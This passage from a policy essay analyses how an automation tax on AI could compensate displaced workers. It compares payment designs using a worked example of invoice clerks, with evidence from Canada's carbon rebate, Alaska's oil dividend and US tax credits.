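The choice between a work credit and a basic income depends a lot on whether displaced people can move into useful jobs. If a displaced clerk can become a care worker, topping up her wage helps her and gets useful work done. But if AI can do every job she could be hired for, the credit either pays her nothing or subsidises work that a machine would do for less.

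Some people would still want the work. Dynan and colleagues cite an experiment in a refugee camp in which employment raised wellbeing by more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working temporarily without pay. A refugee camp is very different from an invoice office, and the people in it had few other ways to fill a day. But the finding is a reason not to judge designs by income alone.

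### Can anyone prove that a machine took the job?

An automation tax seems to call for paying the people automation harms, and several proposals would do so. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues for a separate AI Displacement Insurance to provide money and retraining. Deciding who qualifies for such programs is difficult.

Suppose the clerk's firm installs invoice software the same year it loses its largest customer, then cuts her hours. The firm may not know how much of the cut is due to the software. If it owed more tax for cuts caused by automation, it would have a reason to blame the lost customer, while the clerk would have a reason to blame the software. Officials running Trade Adjustment Assistance also had to establish causes, but they could at least check whether imports of the same goods had risen. Dynan and colleagues expect causes to be harder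 to establish for AI because it affects so much of the economy at once. They also doubt that it is fair to help someone who loses a job to AI but not someone who loses one to an older machine.

The government could insure everyone whose pay has fallen, whatever the cause, but this costs more. If six other people in the clerk's country had also lost $5,000 of pay, for instance because a shop closed, the $68,000 would have to cover 24 people instead of 18, and each payment would drop from $3,778 to $2,833. That would be a modest reduction in exchange for avoiding disputes about causes. Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which workers qualify if they were part of a mass layoff, if employment in their occupation is shrinking, or if their pay is much lower after they find new work. Officials can check all three without determining whether software caused the loss.

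The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends ordinary unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 states and pays people because they lost a job, whatever the reason. That is a strong practical case for using it in a sudden wave of layoffs, but the case is weaker for lasting losses because most states pay for at most 26 weeks. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that the system limits eligibility and ties benefits to past wages. Contractors and people entering the job market for the first time usually get nothing.

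Any payment that depends on a measured loss would miss new entrants to the labour market. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer young clerks, a 22-year-old who would have earned $30,000 has lost no job and has no previous wage to compare with. A universal rebate or an income-based payment would still reach her.

### Which payments survive politically

Advocates of universal payments often argue that politicians can easily cut a programme for the poor alone because few voters receive it. In the clerk's country, everyone except the five owners gains from the universal rebate. Only 30 people receive the income-based payment, 28 the work credit and 18 the wage insurance, so at least 65 of the 95 people who are not owners would lose nothing if a new government abolished any one of these. Alaska's dividend, which every resident receives, has survived, while Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid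 a small number of displaced workers, lapsed.

Political support for a payment may depend less on how many people receive it than on whether voters think the recipients earned it. Dynan and colleagues attribute the strength of Social Security and Medicare to the view that workers have paid for their benefits, and to the fact that most recipients are retired. A universal payment to people of working age has neither advantage. The earned income tax credit goes only to people on low and moderate pay, but it has lasted since 1975 because they have to work to get it.

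Surveys lean slightly the same way. Dynan and colleagues report one that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if robots and AI did almost all paid work. A guaranteed public job was the choice of 39%, while 31% chose a universal monthly payment, 6% chose no general help at all, and the rest were unsure. In a Milken-Harris poll reported by Fortune (2026), workers backed wage insurance and preferred help with the transition over payments to sit it out. Only 27% of them expected to be better off in five years, compared with 68% of business leaders. Answers about an imagined future are weak evidence of how people will vote once they have lost a job, and almost a third of Americans in the first survey already chose a universal payment, though the US has never had one nationally.

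Voters' tolerance for people who don't work also seems to depend on age. Dynan and colleagues cite a German study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they retired, although they were no more likely to be working. The study's explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. For clerks in their late fifties who are unlikely to retrain, an early pension might therefore be kinder and easier to defend than the same money paid as an unemployment benefit.

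### Combining the designs

No single design covers both the clerk who has lost a sixth of her pay and the one who has lost all of it. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes two tiers of support. Workers displaced by AI would first get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance to help them move into new work. If joblessness were large and lasting, an income guarantee would become the main support. The first tier requires deciding who was displaced by AI, but a government could adopt the two-tier structure and use the looser tests that Dynan and colleagues suggest.

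The clerk's country could do something similar with its $68,000. Wage insurance at the old US rate of one half would give each of the eighteen working clerks $2,500 and cost $45,000. The remaining $23,000 could pay each jobless clerk $5,000 and each cleaner $1,300. A jobless clerk would then receive more than under any of the four designs alone, but only a sixth of what she has lost.

This mix works because only two clerks are out of work. If ten of the twenty had lost their jobs, paying them $5,000 each would cost $50,000, and wage insurance for the other ten would cost another $25,000. Together, these would exceed the budget even if the cleaners received nothing. The government would have to raise more money or cut the insurance just when the remaining clerks were most likely to need it.

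## How much of each dollar reaches the households that lost income?

The payment designs above divided $68,000 as if everyone claimed what they were due and no clerk paid any of the tax herself. In practice, a dollar of automation tax has to survive several steps before a clerk can spend it. People often call all of these steps "pass-through", but a scheme can do well at one and badly at another, so it helps to ask about them separately:

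- who bears the tax: firms' owners, their workers or their customers
- how much revenue the government loses to avoidance, collection costs and lower receipts from other taxes
- what share of the payments the rules aim at households that lost pay
- what share of those households claim the money
- how much of it they spend

The best evidence on most of these steps comes from governments that have returned money from fuel or oil to households. Some of the gains from automation spread without any scheme, so a tax and rebate have to improve on that.

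### What spreads without a scheme

When investors expect a company to profit from AI, its share price rises and its shareholders become richer. Chakrabarti (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that gaps between US income groups have widened most clearly in wealth, especially financial assets, and less in pay. Her figures reflect all causes, not just AI.

Bayraktar estimates how much of a gain in share prices turns into spending. The richest tenth of US households by wealth own 87.4% of company shares and mutual funds, so they receive 87.4 cents of each extra dollar. Bayraktar assumes that they spend 0.8 cents of every dollar they gain and that everyone else spends 7.5 cents:

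(0.874 × 0.8) + (0.126 × 7.5) = 1.64 cents

The poorer half of households own 1.1% of the shares, so they gain about a cent of each dollar and, at the same rate, spend less than a tenth of a cent.

The 1.64 cents is rough because the 0.8-cent rate describes the top fifth of households by income, while the 87.4% describes the top tenth by wealth. Both spending rates come from *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve note by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025). They also estimated that households spend only about 1 cent of each extra dollar of shares, which would cut Bayraktar's figure by more than a third.

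In the economy-wide calculation described earlier, the 1.64 cents of shareholders' spending and 0.5 cents of higher pay for other workers offset 85.8% of the 2.5 cents of pay that exposed workers lose. By this calculation, automation slightly harms the US economy of 2026. But both pay figures are assumptions. If exposed workers lose between 1.5 and 3.5 cents and other workers gain between 0 and 1.5 cents, the result ranges from a net loss of 1.86 cents to a net gain of 1.64 cents.

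The calculation also mixes pay with spending. It counts all of the exposed workers' lost pay, because Bayraktar values that pay for its own sake, but only the part of the shareholders' gain that they spend. If exposed workers and other workers both spend 70 cents of each dollar they earn, exposed workers spend 1.75 cents less, while shareholders and other workers together spend 1.99 cents more, so the result becomes slightly positive.

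Even a positive result would not mean that anyone had compensated the people who lost income. In the clerk's country, automation raised the owners' profits by $420,000 a year. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of lasting annual profit, shares there rise by $8.4 million. At 1.64 cents for each dollar of added share value, spending rises by about $138,000, which is more than the $120,000 in pay the clerks lost. The result is positive by Bayraktar's measure, although no clerk has received anything.

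Gains can also reach workers as higher pay, but the US evidence for that was weak in early 2026. Bayraktar reports that output per hour in the first quarter was 2.9% higher than a year earlier, while real hourly pay fell 0.5% during the quarter. It was early to judge, because only 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year, though these firms tended to be large.

Bayraktar proposes a surcharge on large firms' AI profits above the level they earned before adopting AI, to be charged only when the calculation turns negative. Firms would not owe it in years when workers shared the gains. The government would return the money through a refundable tax credit, which people receive as cash even if they owe no tax, with larger credits for low-wealth workers in exposed jobs. With current data, though, whether the surcharge applied would depend on which assumptions officials chose.

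### Spending out of wealth and out of cash

People spend a much smaller share of a rise in their wealth than of a cash payment. Someone whose shares gain $1,000 usually sells nothing and spends a little more each year, while someone with $1,000 in the bank may need most of a $1,000 payment for rent.

Beach and colleagues estimated both kinds of spending from national data for 1964 to 2011:

spending = 0.65 × income other than government payments + 0.035 × wealth + government payments

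The separate 7.5-cent figure covers four fifths of the country, so it is not an estimate for poor households. The equation has no coefficient on government payments because Beach and colleagues assumed that households spend every dollar of them, so it is not evidence that households do.

Vivalt and colleagues' cash trial is better evidence. Its results imply that low-income households spent roughly 70 cents more for each dollar they received.

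Economists disagree about how much the distribution of wealth affects total spending. Beach and colleagues found that growing concentration explained almost 89% of the weak recovery in US consumer spending after the 2008 recession. Debortoli and Galí (*Heterogeneity and Aggregate Consumption*, 2025) added measures of the wealth and income distributions to a standard consumption equation and found they made a negligible difference. Current disposable income mattered a lot, which suggests many people spend their income as it arrives. If Debortoli and Galí are right, moving shares from rich to poor households would do little for total spending, but a regular payment would still raise a poor household's spending.

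### Who pays for the payment

Canada's fuel charge was one of the closest national equivalents to a tax with a household rebate. From 2019 the federal government taxed fossil fuels in most provinces, starting at 20 Canadian dollars per tonne of emissions and reaching 80 in 2024. By then, 93% of the money went back to households. Each household's rebate depended on its number of adults and children and on whether it was rural, but not on its income.

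*A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* (2024), by the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses public finances for Canada's parliament, estimated who gained. The table gives the results in Canadian dollars for the average Ontario household in each fifth of the income distribution in 2024–25. The charge includes what households paid through higher prices and the sales tax on the charge itself.

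| Households by income | Rebate | Charge paid | Gain or loss | Gain or loss, counting lower pay and investment income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $773 | $404 | +$369 | +$322 |
| Second fifth | $874 | $614 | +$260 | +$88 |
| Middle fifth | $968 | $851 | +$117 | −$241 |
| Fourth fifth | $1,113 | $966 | +$147 | −$432 |
| Richest fifth | $1,194 | $1,220 | −$26 | −$1,729 |

The poorest fifth gained on both measures, but more than half of their rebate only offset the charge. They got about 16 cents of each dollar that Ontario households received, rather than 20, because they tend to live in smaller households.

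The Budget Officer's projections for Ontario in 2030 imply that, without the rebate, the charge would have taken about 2% of the poorest fifth's disposable income and 0.6% of the richest fifth's.

The last column of the table shows why supporters and opponents of the charge could both cite the same office. On the narrower measure, the average household gained in four of the five groups. When the analysts also counted the pay and investment income lost because the charge shrank the economy, only the two poorest groups gained. Canada's environment ministry estimated that in 2030 the charge would reduce labour income by 1.4% and capital income by 2.3% in the provinces that paid it. If workers as a group earn twice as much as owners of capital, workers would bear about 55% of that lost income.

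An automation tax should leave clerks better off than this, because it raises the price of the software that competes with them. In the clerk's country, an $80,000 tax raised the clerks' total pay by $20,000, or 25 cents per dollar of tax. The rest of the burden could fall on owners or customers, and nobody has measured the split.

An automation tax could hurt poor customers by raising prices. Hacioglu-Hoke and Feler (2026), a Federal Reserve paper summarised in Wichita Liberty's *Paying More and Buying Less*, found that price rises from the 2025 US tariffs weighed more heavily on poorer households. But tariffs fall on goods, while almost every kind of business pays for invoice software, including those that mostly serve rich customers. An automation tax might therefore spread price rises more evenly between rich and poor customers.

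If customers paid the whole tax in proportion to their incomes, the twenty clerks would pay about 5 cents of each dollar, because they receive about 5% of national income. If owners paid half the tax, the clerks' share would be 2.5 cents. If customers paid all of it and the tax was distributed like Canada's fuel charge, the clerks' share could reach 10 cents, because Ontario's poorest fifth paid about a tenth of what households paid.

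### How much revenue goes missing

Canada returned all the money it collected from the charge, but the charge still added to the deficit. The Budget Officer estimated that it would collect $13.0 billion in 2024–25. Because the charge reduced pay and investment income, income tax receipts net of benefits would fall by $1.9 billion, while sales tax on the charge would bring in $0.4 billion. The deficit would therefore grow by $1.5 billion, or about 12 cents for each dollar collected, rising to 16 cents by 2030.

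These figures leave out administrative costs and evasion, which Bayraktar's model assumes take 15% of revenue. In the clerk's country, the $80,000 tax reduced other receipts by $9,000 and cost $12,000 to collect, which leaves $59,000, or 74 cents in the dollar. The earlier examples paid out $68,000, so the government would have had to borrow the difference, as Canada did.

Exemptions and disputes can also shrink the tax base. In November 2023 Canada suspended the charge on home heating oil until March 2027. Saskatchewan's government then stopped handing over the charge on home heating. The Angus Reid Institute's *Raise, pause, abolish* (2024) describes this as illegal. An automation tax would be more prone to exemptions and disputes, because an automated task is much harder to define and measure than natural gas.

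### Equal payments in Alaska

Alaska pays its yearly dividend from the investment earnings of a state fund built with oil revenue (Berman 2018). Saport (2017), in *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska*, reports an estimate that the payment lifted about 25,000 people out of poverty in 2015 and cut the number of poor Alaskans by about a third. A later study, *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024), puts the reduction at 20% to 40% over the years since 1990.

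Yet the same study found that the payment reduced Alaska's Gini coefficient by only 0.02. The two results are compatible because an equal payment is a large addition to a small income and a tiny addition to a large one. Adding the same sum to everyone's income changes the Gini like this:

new Gini = old Gini × average income ÷ (average income + payment)

If average income were $40,000 and the Gini were 0.42, paying everyone $2,000 would lower the Gini to 0.40. The payment would lift someone $1,500 below the poverty line above it, and raise the income of someone earning $1 million by 0.2%.

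The payment helped most where jobs were scarce. Alaska Common Ground's *Effects of PFDs on Poverty Among Rural Alaska Natives* (2018) reports that without the payment, more than 28% of rural Alaska Natives would have been poor between 2011 and 2015, compared with about 11% of all Alaskans. This is encouraging for places where automation removes most of the available work.

Alaska also avoids the problem in the Ontario table. The state pays its dividend from part of the earnings of a fund it owns, so no household pays higher prices or loses wages to fund it. A government that taxes software has no such asset, and its revenue rises and falls with firms' decisions to automate. Senator Sanders's proposal to take shares in AI companies is much closer to the Alaskan model than a token tax is.

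A payment must also keep up with prices. Berman describes how Iran cut its energy subsidies in 2011 and began giving households cash worth 29% of median family income, but inflation soon eroded most of the benefit.

Equal payments also send little of the money to the households that lost income. In the clerk's country, clerks receive 20% of an equal rebate, about 65% of the income-based payment described earlier, and all of a payment limited to clerks.

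### Who claims the money, and who notices it

Many people never collect money they are eligible for. In the best-studied example, the US earned income tax credit, the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, estimates that about one in five eligible taxpayers do not claim it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the agency, reports that participation is substantially lower among workers without children, a group that would include the clerk.

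Canadians had to file a tax return to receive the carbon rebate, but *Simple on Paper, Complex in Practice*, a paper from the C.D. Howe Institute think tank, estimates that about 3.6% of potential filers, or 1.2 million people, do not file. An older study cited in CTV News' *A new tax filing system could give Canadians more than 1 billion* put the share at 10% to 12%.

Poor people are less likely to file tax returns. Statistics Canada's *Social assistance recipients in Canada* (2025) found that people under 65 who receive social assistance are much less likely to file than the general population. A clerk who loses her job and owes no tax may see no reason to file, so a payment through the tax system could miss her when her loss is largest.

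Governments can reduce this problem by filing tax returns for people. CFJC Today's *Automatic tax filing could give the average non-filer more than $2K* (2026) reports an estimate that automatic filing could give the average Canadian non-filer more than $2,000 a year in benefits. But the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Delivering Automatic Federal Benefits for Low-Income Individuals* (2026) notes that the first phase of Canada's plan will reach only a small share of non-filers.

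Households may also receive a rebate without noticing it. In March 2024, the Angus Reid Institute found that only half of the people in Canada's eligible provinces were certain that their household had received a carbon rebate, and 17% believed that it had not. Only 19% thought they came out ahead, although the government said that four in five households got back more than they paid in carbon charges. *Carbon pricing needs a makeover*, in The Globe and Mail, found that most of the banks it checked had labelled the deposit with something like "Canada CAI", which few customers would recognise.

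Households that overlooked the deposit still had the money, but the confusion reduced support for the policy. Three quarters of those who felt they paid more than they received wanted to abolish the charge, compared with 9% of those satisfied with their rebate. Some of this difference probably arises because people who dislike a tax are quicker to believe that it costs them money. Support for carbon pricing fell from 65% in December 2021 to 46% in October 2023, according to the OECD's *Exploring Opportunities to Increase Canadians’ Awareness and Understanding*.

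Canada ended its consumer carbon charge on 1 April 2025 and began sending households a last payment on 22 April, worth 151 Canadian dollars to a single adult in Ontario (Government of Canada, *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025*, 2025). Prime Minister Mark Carney had called the charge "too divisive when we should be pulling together" (Daily Hive, 2025).

Canada ended its consumer carbon tax and the rebate it funded, but kept the carbon price that large industrial firms pay. An automation tax would resemble the industrial price, because firms would pay it and most voters would see only the rebate. That might make it easier to defend than a charge at the petrol pump. But families that relied on automation payments would still risk losing them if the tax were repealed.

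### Following one dollar

The evidence gives a range for each step between the tax and the clerks. The middle figures are for an income-based payment that people have to claim.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue left after losses | 71% | 74% | 88% | Canada's budget cost, with or without Bayraktar's assumed 15% loss |
| Share aimed at clerks | 20% | 65% | 100% | Equal, income-based and clerks-only payments |
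| Share that clerks claim | 65% | 80% | 96% | US tax credit and Canadian filing; the 65% is an assumption |
| Tax that clerks bear, in cents per dollar | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | Customers pay all, half or none |
| Share that clerks spend | 65% | 70% | 100% | Federal Reserve note and US cash trial |

All the steps multiply except the tax that clerks bear, which comes off what they have received. With an income-based payment, the sum is:

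(100 cents × 0.74 × 0.65 × 0.80) − 2.5 = 36 cents

The next table repeats this for the other two designs, assuming that 96% of clerks receive an equal payment and 80% claim either of the others. The rate is higher for the equal payment because the government needs only a tax return to send it.

| Cents left from $1 of automation tax | Equal payment | Income-based payment | Clerks only |
|---|---|---|---|
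| After lost revenue | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Aimed at clerks | 15 | 48 | 74 |
| Claimed by clerks | 14 | 38 | 59 |
| After the clerks' own share of the tax | 12 | 36 | 57 |
| Spent by clerks | 8 | 25 | 40 |

With an equal payment, the payment rule causes by far the largest loss to the clerks, because 59 of the 74 cents go to other people. With an income-based payment, lost revenue and payments to other people each take 26 cents. If only clerks qualify, lost revenue is the largest item, followed by the 15 cents that clerks fail to claim.

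These losses are not equally bad. When part of an income-based payment goes to a cleaner instead of a clerk, the money still reaches someone poor. Money spent collecting the tax helps nobody. A clerk who saves some of the money is still better off, so saving is not really a loss, although local shops gain less.

After subtracting their own share of the tax, clerks receive 20 to 55 cents of each dollar from an income-based payment, 36 to 84 cents from a payment to clerks only, and 2 to 17 cents from an equal payment. The range for an equal payment uses a low claim rate of 88%, from the older Canadian filing estimate. Even the best case for an equal payment is worse for clerks than the worst case for an income-based one, so the choice of payment rule matters more than the uncertainty about collection, claims and prices, though that uncertainty is large.

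Paying people automatically would also raise the clerks' share. If 96% of eligible clerks received the income-based payment instead of 80%, clerks would get about 44 cents of each dollar instead of 36.

In the version of the example with two jobless clerks, the twenty clerks together have still lost $150,000 of pay after the tax has slowed automation. The $80,000 raised by the tax would give them about $9,400 (6% of the lost pay) through an equal payment, $28,800 (19%) through an income-based payment and $45,400 (30%) if only clerks qualified.

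Under an equal payment, the clerks would gain about twice as much from higher wages (25 cents per dollar of tax) as from the rebate (12 cents). The example assumes that firms would respond to the tax by giving work back to clerks. If firms sent the invoices to a cheaper office abroad instead, the clerks would get only the rebate.
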